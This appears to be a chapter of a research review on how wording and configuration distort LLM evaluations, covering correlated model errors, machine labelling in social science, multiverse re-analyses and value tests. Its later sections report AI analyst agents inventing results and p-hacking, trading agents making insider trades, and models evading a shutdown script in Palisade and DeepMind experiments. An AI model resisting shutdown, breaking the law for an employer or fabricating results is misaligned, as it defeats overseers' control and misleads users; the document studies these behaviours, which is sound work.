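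Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. For questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

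Random choice is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Also, if the answer key is wrong, good models will seem to make the same mistake. Both effects could explain part of the result. Ding's stricter comparison allows for each model's preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, when about 5 would be expected. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was 6 out of 12, which could be chance.

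Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

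The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%.

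Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But ambiguity does not seem to explain everything, since Kohli's estimate of independent votes was much higher for human annotators on the same data, at 5.8.

Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues show that the share of false claims that two models both accept is

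*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, the models both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that errs 15% of the time reduces it to 8.1%.

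The two correlations are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activations of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different developer.

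Shared errors rarely extend to every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of MATH-500 questions, but that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 GPQA questions. The format probably explains part of the difference. GPQA questions have four options, so if ten models guess at random, at least one will be right 94% of the time. A correct answer from one model also doesn't help a user who can't tell which model is right.

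Many of these tasks can be checked more independently than by asking another language model. Jacomy and Borra compared the dates with Wikipedia, Honarvar and colleagues ran the programs, and anyone with the gene table could sort it by p-value in a spreadsheet.

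## Published research re-run under many configurations

A published study normally reports the result of one set of choices, such as which texts to keep, which model labels them and which statistical test to run. Multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016, runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four steps: list the decisions that could have gone another way, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and repeat the analysis for the rest. Three decisions with two, three and four options give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 analyses. Readers can then see whether the conclusion holds and which decisions it depends on.

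### Wrong conclusions from machine labels

Many social scientists now have a language model label their texts and then run statistics on the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets, including tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

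Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each configuration. A configuration led to a wrong conclusion if it gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. They call this LLM hacking, after p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result), but the term also covers honest mistakes.

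Let *L*(φ) be 1 if configuration φ leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 if it does not. Then

risk = average of *L*(φ) over all reasonable configurations

feasibility = 1 if *L*(φ) = 1 for at least one reasonable configuration, and 0 otherwise

Risk applies to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration at random, and feasibility to one who searches for a configuration that gives a particular wrong result.

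The risk was about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest. For GPT-4o, 26.3% of tests gave a false positive when the human labels showed no difference. When the labels did show a difference, 31.7% of tests missed it and 4.3% reversed its direction. The risk is the average of the error rates in these two cases, (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or about 31%. The smallest models did no better than an analyst who always reported "no difference" without reading the texts, which would also give a risk of 50%.

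The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks about ideology, factual accuracy and framing. Even when a model reached the right conclusion, its estimate of the effect size was usually wrong. Only 2.7% of the differences that GPT-4o correctly detected were within 10% of the size calculated from human labels.

Some of the errors are less serious than they sound, because Baumann and colleagues treated a p-value of 0.049 from the human labels as a real difference and 0.051 as no difference. A tiny change in the labels could therefore count as a wrong conclusion. The false positive rate rose to nearly 70% when the human p-value was just above 0.05, but wrong conclusions were also common far from the threshold. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% figure is not an estimate for current models.

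### How accurate labels can mislead

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model can label 95% of texts correctly and still bias the results if its errors depend on the variables being studied. Suppose a study has 1,000 Labour sentences and 1,000 Conservative sentences, and 30% of each party's sentences are right-wing. The model labels every Labour sentence correctly but wrongly marks 100 Conservative sentences as right-wing, perhaps because it associates the party's vocabulary with the right. Its accuracy is 95%, yet 40% of Conservative sentences now appear right-wing, compared with 30% of Labour's. The standard error of this 10-point gap is 2.1 points, so the false result is highly significant, and collecting more sentences would make it even more significant.

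Errors unrelated to party do less harm. If the model mislabels a random 5% of all sentences, any real gap shrinks by a tenth, which makes it harder to detect but does not create a false one.

A model's overall accuracy therefore does not show whether it is safe to use in a particular study. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as "an implicit choice of a particular error profile". In one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, some configurations scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels, but still had a risk of 50%. High agreement between human labellers did not predict a low risk either.

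### Average risk and deliberate search

Baumann and colleagues report that a researcher who could choose freely among the models and prompts could obtain a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98.1% of the real differences, and reverse 68.3% of them. They also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk. These findings are compatible because the variance figure describes averages, while the other percentages describe the worst case.

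Suppose two prompts each give a false positive on 30 of 100 hypotheses, but never on the same ones. The risk of a false positive is 30% with either prompt, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who tries both prompts and reports the more convenient result can get a false positive on 60 hypotheses. This is the interaction between item and wording described earlier, with hypotheses in place of items.

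The "less than 1%" also covers only two features of prompt design, whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance, and paraphrasing was not one of them, so any effect it had would be in the other 84.6%. Labelling accuracy was a separate predictor, so much of the benefit of a better prompt counts as an effect of accuracy rather than of prompt design.

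The abstract attributes the ease of manipulation to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the 94.4% also required a choice among 18 models, some of them very weak. With at least five prompts per model, that gave 90 or more configurations. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven strongest models, a false positive was available for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference, and 68.1% of real differences could be made to disappear. These models gave false positives 27% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, 35 configurations (seven models with five prompts each) would almost always include at least one false positive. The 69.7% is about what four independent attempts would give. Strong models repeat one another's mistakes, so a dishonest researcher has fewer independent chances, but still enough to find a false positive for most of these hypotheses.

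### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can avoid biased machine labels by having people label a random sample and using only those labels. With 100 human labels, the false positive rate in Baumann and colleagues' tests was about 10%. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. However, a small sample alone misses more real differences.

Statistical correction uses the human-labeled sample to estimate the model's errors and subtract them. In the two-party example, suppose people label 100 random sentences from each party. They would find that the model had wrongly marked about 10 of the Conservative sentences as right-wing and none of the Labour ones. Subtracting 10 percentage points from the share of Conservative sentences marked right-wing removes the false gap.

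| Method | Average estimated gap (true gap is 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for all 2,000 sentences | 10 points | 2.1 points |
| Human labels for 200 sentences | 0 points | 6.5 points |
| Model labels corrected with the 200 human labels | 0 points | 3.5 points |

The correction works well here because the model makes few errors. If the model mislabelled between a fifth and a third of the sentences, depending on the kind of error, the corrected estimate would be as noisy as the one from the human sample. This may be why correction did less well in Baumann and colleagues' tests, where labelling was poor on many tasks. They tried two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. The second also chooses which texts people should label by predicting where the model is likely to be wrong. Both methods reduced false positives, but the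 rate at which they missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels.

Using 1,000 human labels and no model had the lowest overall risk of the 21 remedies tested, about 20%. Most of that risk must come from missed differences. Strong models did help when researchers could afford only very few human labels. Choosing the model that performed best on the human sample reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

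Researchers can also register their model, prompt and settings before they see any results. This prevents them from searching for a convenient configuration, but if a randomly chosen configuration has a 31% risk, registering it does not lower that risk.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model that does not exist yet, so they cannot try out prompts on it. This helps only if prompts that produce false effects on today's model don't produce them on the next one, but models often share errors. The study's test for false effects was also lenient. On one task, it counted a configuration as hacked if at least 53% of the labels were "Day 2" when 50% was expected. With 100 items, coin tosses would reach that threshold nearly a third of the time.

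Baumann and colleagues recommend registering several configurations and reporting the results from all of them. This makes selective reporting harder and shows readers how much the result varies, but it requires more computing. It cannot reveal a bias that all the configurations share, so it works best alongside a human sample.

### Re-analyses of published studies

Linde and colleagues ran multiverse analyses of three published studies in computational social science. The first had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with China. They varied six decisions, including the keywords that identify an article about China, the measure of trade and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original. Intervals included zero almost only when they measured trade by exports and required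 ten keyword matches per article. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on these six decisions, although one of the researchers, Chung-hong Chan, also wrote the original study.

The second study had found that in primary school classes, helpful children have more friends and children tend to be friends with others who are about as helpful as they are. The first finding held in nearly all of the 324 combinations, with only five intervals including zero. The second held in just 47. Even with the original measure of similarity, the absolute difference in helpfulness, only 41 of 162 results were significant, and with the squared difference only 6 of 162 were.

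Many of the new analyses used less data, so those numbers do not show that the second finding is false. The original study had 34 classes, but its model fitted acceptably in only 12. Linde and colleagues used automatic rules to reject poor fits, which left between 3 and 12 classes depending on the combination. With fewer classes, the intervals widened and more of them included zero.

The third study used a language model to label sentences by German politicians and found that politicians from left-leaning parties express more "communion" (roughly, warmth and concern for others). The original researchers had tried several methods and chosen DeepSeek-V3 because it scored best against human labels. Linde and colleagues ran 960 combinations of labelling method, training data, sample and statistical test. The labelling methods included four language models and older techniques that train a classifier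 on human-labelled sentences. Most estimates had the same direction as the original, but most intervals included zero when the sample had an equal number of sentences from each party. That sample had 2,100 sentences instead of 15,000, so lower precision is a likely reason.

The choice of language model affected both the estimates and the amount of missing data. Teuken, one of the four models, failed to give a usable label for more than half of the sentences in every configuration, while Gemma 3 failed on fewer than 1%. Failures were also more common for some parties than others, which could bias a comparison between parties even if every usable label were correct. The support vector machine, an older method, labelled every sentence and did about as well as several newer methods. Linde and colleagues did not re-run DeepSeek-V3 because they considered remotely hosted models impossible to reproduce,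 so their multiverse does not include the model behind the original result.

Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, obtained a much less reassuring result without using language models. They re-analysed a study of how automatic testing of new code affects the way programmers review one another's work. Nine decisions, such as how many months to include before and after the testing was introduced, gave 3,072 combinations. Only six reproduced the published results, and each decision could change a result by itself. The original paper tested four hypotheses, which makes a full match harder than if it had tested one. Bias against the original study is unlikely to explain the low number of matches, since Cassee co-wrote it.

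### Many AI analysts, one data set

AI agents can also make the analytical choices themselves. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a data set, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The agents then cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and wrote a report. The three data sets were the football red-card data described earlier, data from an experiment on AI assistance for programmers, and American surveys about television news and political views.

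The study consisted of 4,946 runs with four models. An AI auditor checked the records of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The runs that passed still led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on the television data some estimates were positive and others negative.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the agent to search for supporting results. Between these extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television data and by 66 on the programming data. These effects mostly show that agents will p-hack when a user encourages them to. It would be more worrying if users could bias the result without meaning to, but describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only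 a modest difference.

The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect but did not remove it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of each of the other analysts' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have favoured choices that it would have made itself.

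In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. As in Cui and Alexander's 480 attempts, much of the disagreement came from a few identifiable choices. For the growth of trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of this spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. Dollars and shares are different quantities, so a question that specified which to use would have removed most of the disagreement.

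The agents then revised their work in two rounds. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of the estimates. The spread narrowed sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. In trial runs, agents that were not isolated found and copied each other's files, so a study of this kind has to isolate its agents from one another.

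Cheap agents also make it possible to re-analyse whole fields. The pilot with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while a similar study with human teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), Gao and Xiao had agents re-analyse 324 finance papers under 62,409 combinations of choices. Each paper used one of 13 natural experiments, such as a change in the law that affected only some companies. On average, 68% of the estimates had the same sign as the published result, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

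If an effect did not exist, about 5% of well-calibrated tests on new data would meet the stricter standard, and half would have the right sign. The re-analyses mostly used the same period and events as the original papers, so chance alone would produce somewhat higher figures. The published claims still held up more often than chance would predict, but many depended on particular choices.

The 25% also reflects how well the agents could reconstruct the studies. They found the original researchers' data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for nearly all the others. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Among the papers they could reproduce, 41% of the combinations supported the claim on average, compared with 14% among the rest. Some claims in the second group may be fragile, but for others the agents may have built the wrong data set.

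### Poor choices in a multiverse

A multiverse can make a sound finding look fragile if it contains enough bad analyses. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg raised this objection to a study by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas, which tested results in political science under 3.6 billion combinations, by Linde and colleagues' count. She re-analysed part of the study and argued that a few thoughtful models are a better test than billions of regressions. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she showed that including unjustified models can greatly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings.

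In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers often disagree about which models are justified. For example, political scientists use several measures of democracy, which can lead to different conclusions. If an investigator keeps only one measure, the multiverse no longer tests whether the choice of measure matters. They also point out that when Auspurg's own restricted set is used to test whether countries with stronger unions spend more on welfare, over 65% of the estimates are not significant. This is a good reason not to call the result robust, but it does not show that the association is absent, since an estimate can be positive and still too imprecise to reach significance.

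Padding a set of configurations with near-duplicates can also make a fragile finding look robust. Linde and colleagues imagine a researcher who calculates the average of a billion numbers, then repeats the calculation a million times, each time leaving out one number close to the average. The results would all agree, but this would not be evidence of robustness. A milder form of this problem affects their own analysis of school friendships. Its 324 configurations consist of only 18 versions of the statistical model, each run with 18 combinations of software settings and random seeds.

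The share of analyses that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Suppose a finding holds under option A and fails under option B, so it holds in half of the analyses. If the investigator divides B into three nearly identical options, the finding holds in only a quarter, although the evidence is the same. Separate results for each option are more informative than the overall share, because a reader who thinks B is a mistake can ignore it.

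Linde and colleagues put equally good options in the same multiverse, drop an option if another is clearly better, and analyse options separately if nobody knows which is better. They treated all the labelling methods in the study of politicians as equally good, even though DeepSeek-V3 had scored best, because an accuracy score does not show whether the errors fall more heavily on some parties. That is a good reason to include other accurate methods. Including Teuken's estimates is much harder to defend because the model could not label half of the sentences, though its failure rate is worth reporting.

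They also suggest that independent experts review the list of options before anyone runs the analyses. Gao and Xiao used an AI agent for this review in their finance study, and it sometimes rejected choices that the original researchers had made. To check whether the agent had been too strict, they restored those choices for 251 of the claims, and the average share of analyses supporting a claim rose only from 23% to 26%.

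## Values and dangerous behaviour under changed prompts

Researchers use questionnaires and staged scenarios to infer a model's dispositions, such as whether it favours higher taxes or would break the law to save its employer. They can't check these dispositions directly, as they can check a model's list of genes by sorting a spreadsheet. If the result changes with the wording, the disposition may be an artifact of one prompt, or it may be real but depend on something the prompt describes, just as a person's willingness to lie can depend on who is asking.

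### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It then places each person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each proposition has four possible answers, none of them neutral. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of those studies had forced the models to choose an answer.

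Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models tested never chose an option. Even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral, chose one for only about three quarters of the propositions. Many of the replies that chose no option argued for both sides. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made some models choose more often, but the Llama 2 models stopped answering.

Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways for the two models that answered most reliably. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". On scales from −10 to 10, rewording moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's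 chart for 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

When the prompt asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition, which suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with any statement. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about a particular use, such as writing opinion pieces, rather than about a model's politics in general.

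Those models are long outdated, but wording still matters in newer tests. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Political Compass results across languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 appeared 2.1 points further right in one language than in another, but this difference vanished when the questionnaire was paraphrased. The paraphrased version also placed four of five models further left in Spanish than in English, a pattern that the official wording had mostly hidden. Language affected the results under both wordings, but several of the individual estimates did not hold up. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open models and 14 languages, likewise reports that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's position.

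Models' apparent political leaning can also depend on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Joel P., 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policies and asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Models leaned left on the questionnaire, but their votes were closest to the recommendations of two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a political leaning. When asked the same question in four languages, GPT-5.4 voted consistently 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time.

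### Consistency compared with people

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Röttger and colleagues. They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They took the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" under each version of a question and calculated their average distance from a central value. The result is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between the two answers.

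Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19 on sets of related questions, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. Llama 3's inconsistency was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia.

The comparison with people favours the models, because the participants could only answer yes or no. A person who says yes to one paraphrase and no to another gets an inconsistency score of 0.46. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45% has also changed its answer, but scores only about 0.04. A model that gives every answer a probability of 50% would count as perfectly consistent. This may help explain why base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, looked more consistent than most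 of the chat models built from them.

The two studies also measured stability differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of ten wordings produced the opposite answer, whereas Moore and colleagues averaged the changes. The same model could easily do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore argues that you can't call a model biased if its answers change when a question is rephrased, because a biased person acts similarly in many situations. This standard is too strict, since a model that sided with the landlord under 70% of wordings would be inconsistent but still biased against tenants. Moore also argues that perfect consistency may be undesirable on disputed questions, where a model could reflect a range of views. Some inconsistency on euthanasia, for example, might be good, as long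 as it doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the prompt.

### Choices without a neutral option

A questionnaire can create an apparent preference by leaving out a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs on two scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered it.

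Both results can be true of the same model. Someone who believes that all lives are equal may still show a pattern in forced choices, and a model may have learned to state the accepted view whenever it can. The forced choices would matter if a charity used the model to rank requests for aid and allowed no ties. But they don't support the claim that a fixed ranking of nationalities shapes everything the model writes.

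Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. But that is a demanding standard, because each country's figure averages many people, whose individual inconsistencies largely cancel out. Some of their other changes could reasonably affect the answer. For example, they had models judge cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, who might well look for different things.

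### Personality tests

Researchers often ask a model to take a personality test while playing a persona, a person described in the prompt. The answers should depend more on the persona than on the layout of the prompt. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unsampled Truth* on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five personas, they used five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the option symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E) and the wording of each test item, which makes 5⁴ = 625 prompts for every persona and item.

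They measured each change with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps that probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into another. If a model moves all its probability from "neutral" to "agree", the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, a test with five possible answers per item, the average distance between two equivalent prompts was between 0.5 and 1.05 steps, depending on the model. They then calculated

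artifact share = *A* / (*A* + *P*)

where *A* is the variation explained by the four features that should not matter and *P* is the variation explained by the choice of persona. The artifact share was above 50% for a substantial number of items, including some in the largest models. Task instructions and option symbols usually had more effect than rewording the persona or the item.

This share also depends on how much the five personas differ. If all five descriptions suit equally talkative people, *P* will be close to zero on an item about talkativeness, even for a model that understands the descriptions perfectly. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may not describe the traits fully enough. They also switched reasoning off and took the answers from token probabilities, and log-likelihood scoring exaggerated sensitivity in Hua and colleagues' experiments. The study is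 a good reason to distrust small models as substitutes for survey respondents, but it provides little evidence about the leading models. Low sensitivity is not always a good sign either. Llama 3.2-1B barely reacted to some features, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process them.

A low correlation between sessions can make a stable model look unstable. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that scores from separate sessions were much more strongly correlated when the model had a persona. Without one, openness scores had a correlation of about zero between sessions, even with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. This could mean that the scores were very unstable, but it would also happen if the model gave almost the same score every time, because the only variation left would be random noise.

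Stable scores don't show what a personality test measures in a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) accepts that models' answers are stable enough to score and differ between models. But a model's high score for conscientiousness need not predict careful work, even though a person's might.

### Wording that signals a side

Some rewordings reveal something about the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. On average, the answers moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side whose terms the question used.

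The change of terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three commercial models. The commercial models differed widely, however. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

The user's stated ideology also had a clear effect. Answers to users described as liberal and as conservative differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

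These shifts had a consistent direction, whereas random reactions to wording would mostly cancel out. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this pattern ideological mimicry. They recommend measuring both a model's position under neutral wording and how far it moves in response to signals about the user's politics, because two models with the same position under neutral wording could give very different answers to a conservative user.

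Another of their results is harder to interpret. They had models rate separate statements that contained assumptions from each side, and reversed the scores for one side. A model that simply agreed with every statement would then appear to adopt both positions in turn. The same habit of agreeing could explain why GPT-3.5 and Mistral changed in only one direction in the earlier study.

### A trading agent with inside information

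Staged scenarios test what a model does when it has to act. In one that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024, the model works as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. It receives a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered trading on inside information. A later experiment compared the original scenario with 36 other formulations, running each one 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

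GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B did, at rates that varied enormously. Changing only the name of the trading company had this effect on Llama 3.3:

| Company name | Runs with an illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc (the original name) | 77.3% |
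| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

The 45-point gap between the extremes, with 300 runs each, has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance cannot explain it. Across all the formulations, the spread for Llama 3.3 was 88.7 points. A company's name has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable, so a single figure such as 77.3% is a configuration artifact if presented as the model's general willingness to break the law.

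Some changes in the experiment altered the message's meaning as well as its wording. The original message predicts a surprise merger and says that the stock "will skyrocket". One full rewrite predicts a major acquisition the next day and says that the stock "should jump significantly". It also changes the existing loss on the shares from 7% to 8%. The gain now sounds less certain, and a buyer's shares often fall when it announces an acquisition. An agent weighing profit against risk could reasonably behave differently, so the full rewrites don't isolate the effect of wording, and the changes of name and punctuation are better evidence.

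The zero rates for the GPT and Claude models show that they refused reliably in this scenario, but wording may still influence them. A rate of zero cannot fall, and the test can miss a very small rise (a floor effect). The rise from 43.0% to 88.3% is an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. The same increase would take another model from 0.01% to 0.1%, and 300 runs would usually show no violations at either rate.

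All four models that broke the law did so more often under the published wording than on average across the changed versions. They may have seen the paper in training and imitated the behaviour it describes. But training on the paper could also have taught other models to refuse, so it would not clearly raise the rate. The scenario's designers may also have kept a wording that produced the behaviour well, in which case most changes would make the behaviour less common. Testing models trained before the paper appeared would help separate these explanations.

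### Resistance to being shut down

The most disputed staged scenario concerns whether models try to avoid being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the main experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

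Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if it interrupted their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that conflicting instructions explain this behaviour better than a drive to survive. The company's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter definition of compliance, under which the model failed if it did anything except request the next problem, including trying to save its answers first. Gemini complied in 7% of episodes with no advance instruction about shutdown and in 84% when the prompt told it to comply. A third version of the prompt said that shutdown took priority and that Gemini should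 keep requesting problems. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 episodes, even when told that a newer model would replace it.

The last step combined two changes. In some earlier episodes, Gemini had stopped taking actions because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown, so part of the improvement came from explaining the procedure. With the clarified prompts, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. All three models complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

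Thorstad uses these results to argue that the original experiment is weak evidence of a general danger. The experiment covered one task in which nobody could be harmed, and mainly one model kept resisting once the instructions were clear. But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently. Its researchers also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own, so some reasonable attempts at clarity still fail.

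A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the clarified prompts don't remove the reason for concern, because staying switched on is useful for almost any task and a capable model may work out that it should prevent a shutdown. The commenter argued that explicit instructions only outweigh this reasoning, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the experiment does not show a general tendency towards self-preservation, which is different from reasoning about how to finish an assigned task. The commenter answered that reasoning of this kind, starting from ordinary tasks, was exactly what worried them.

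Both sides expect resistance to disappear when the instructions are clear or the task is over, so these tests cannot show which is right. It would be more informative to give models longer, more important tasks and see whether the same clear instructions still work.

### Shutdown requests in many settings

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) went beyond a single scenario by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' conversations in SWE-chat. Seven models received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

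The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B's rate was similar on SWE-bench, at 0.9%, but higher on Terminal-Bench, at 11.7%, and on SWE-chat, at 6.1%. Its SWE-chat rate was 18.2% when the request was simply to stop now.

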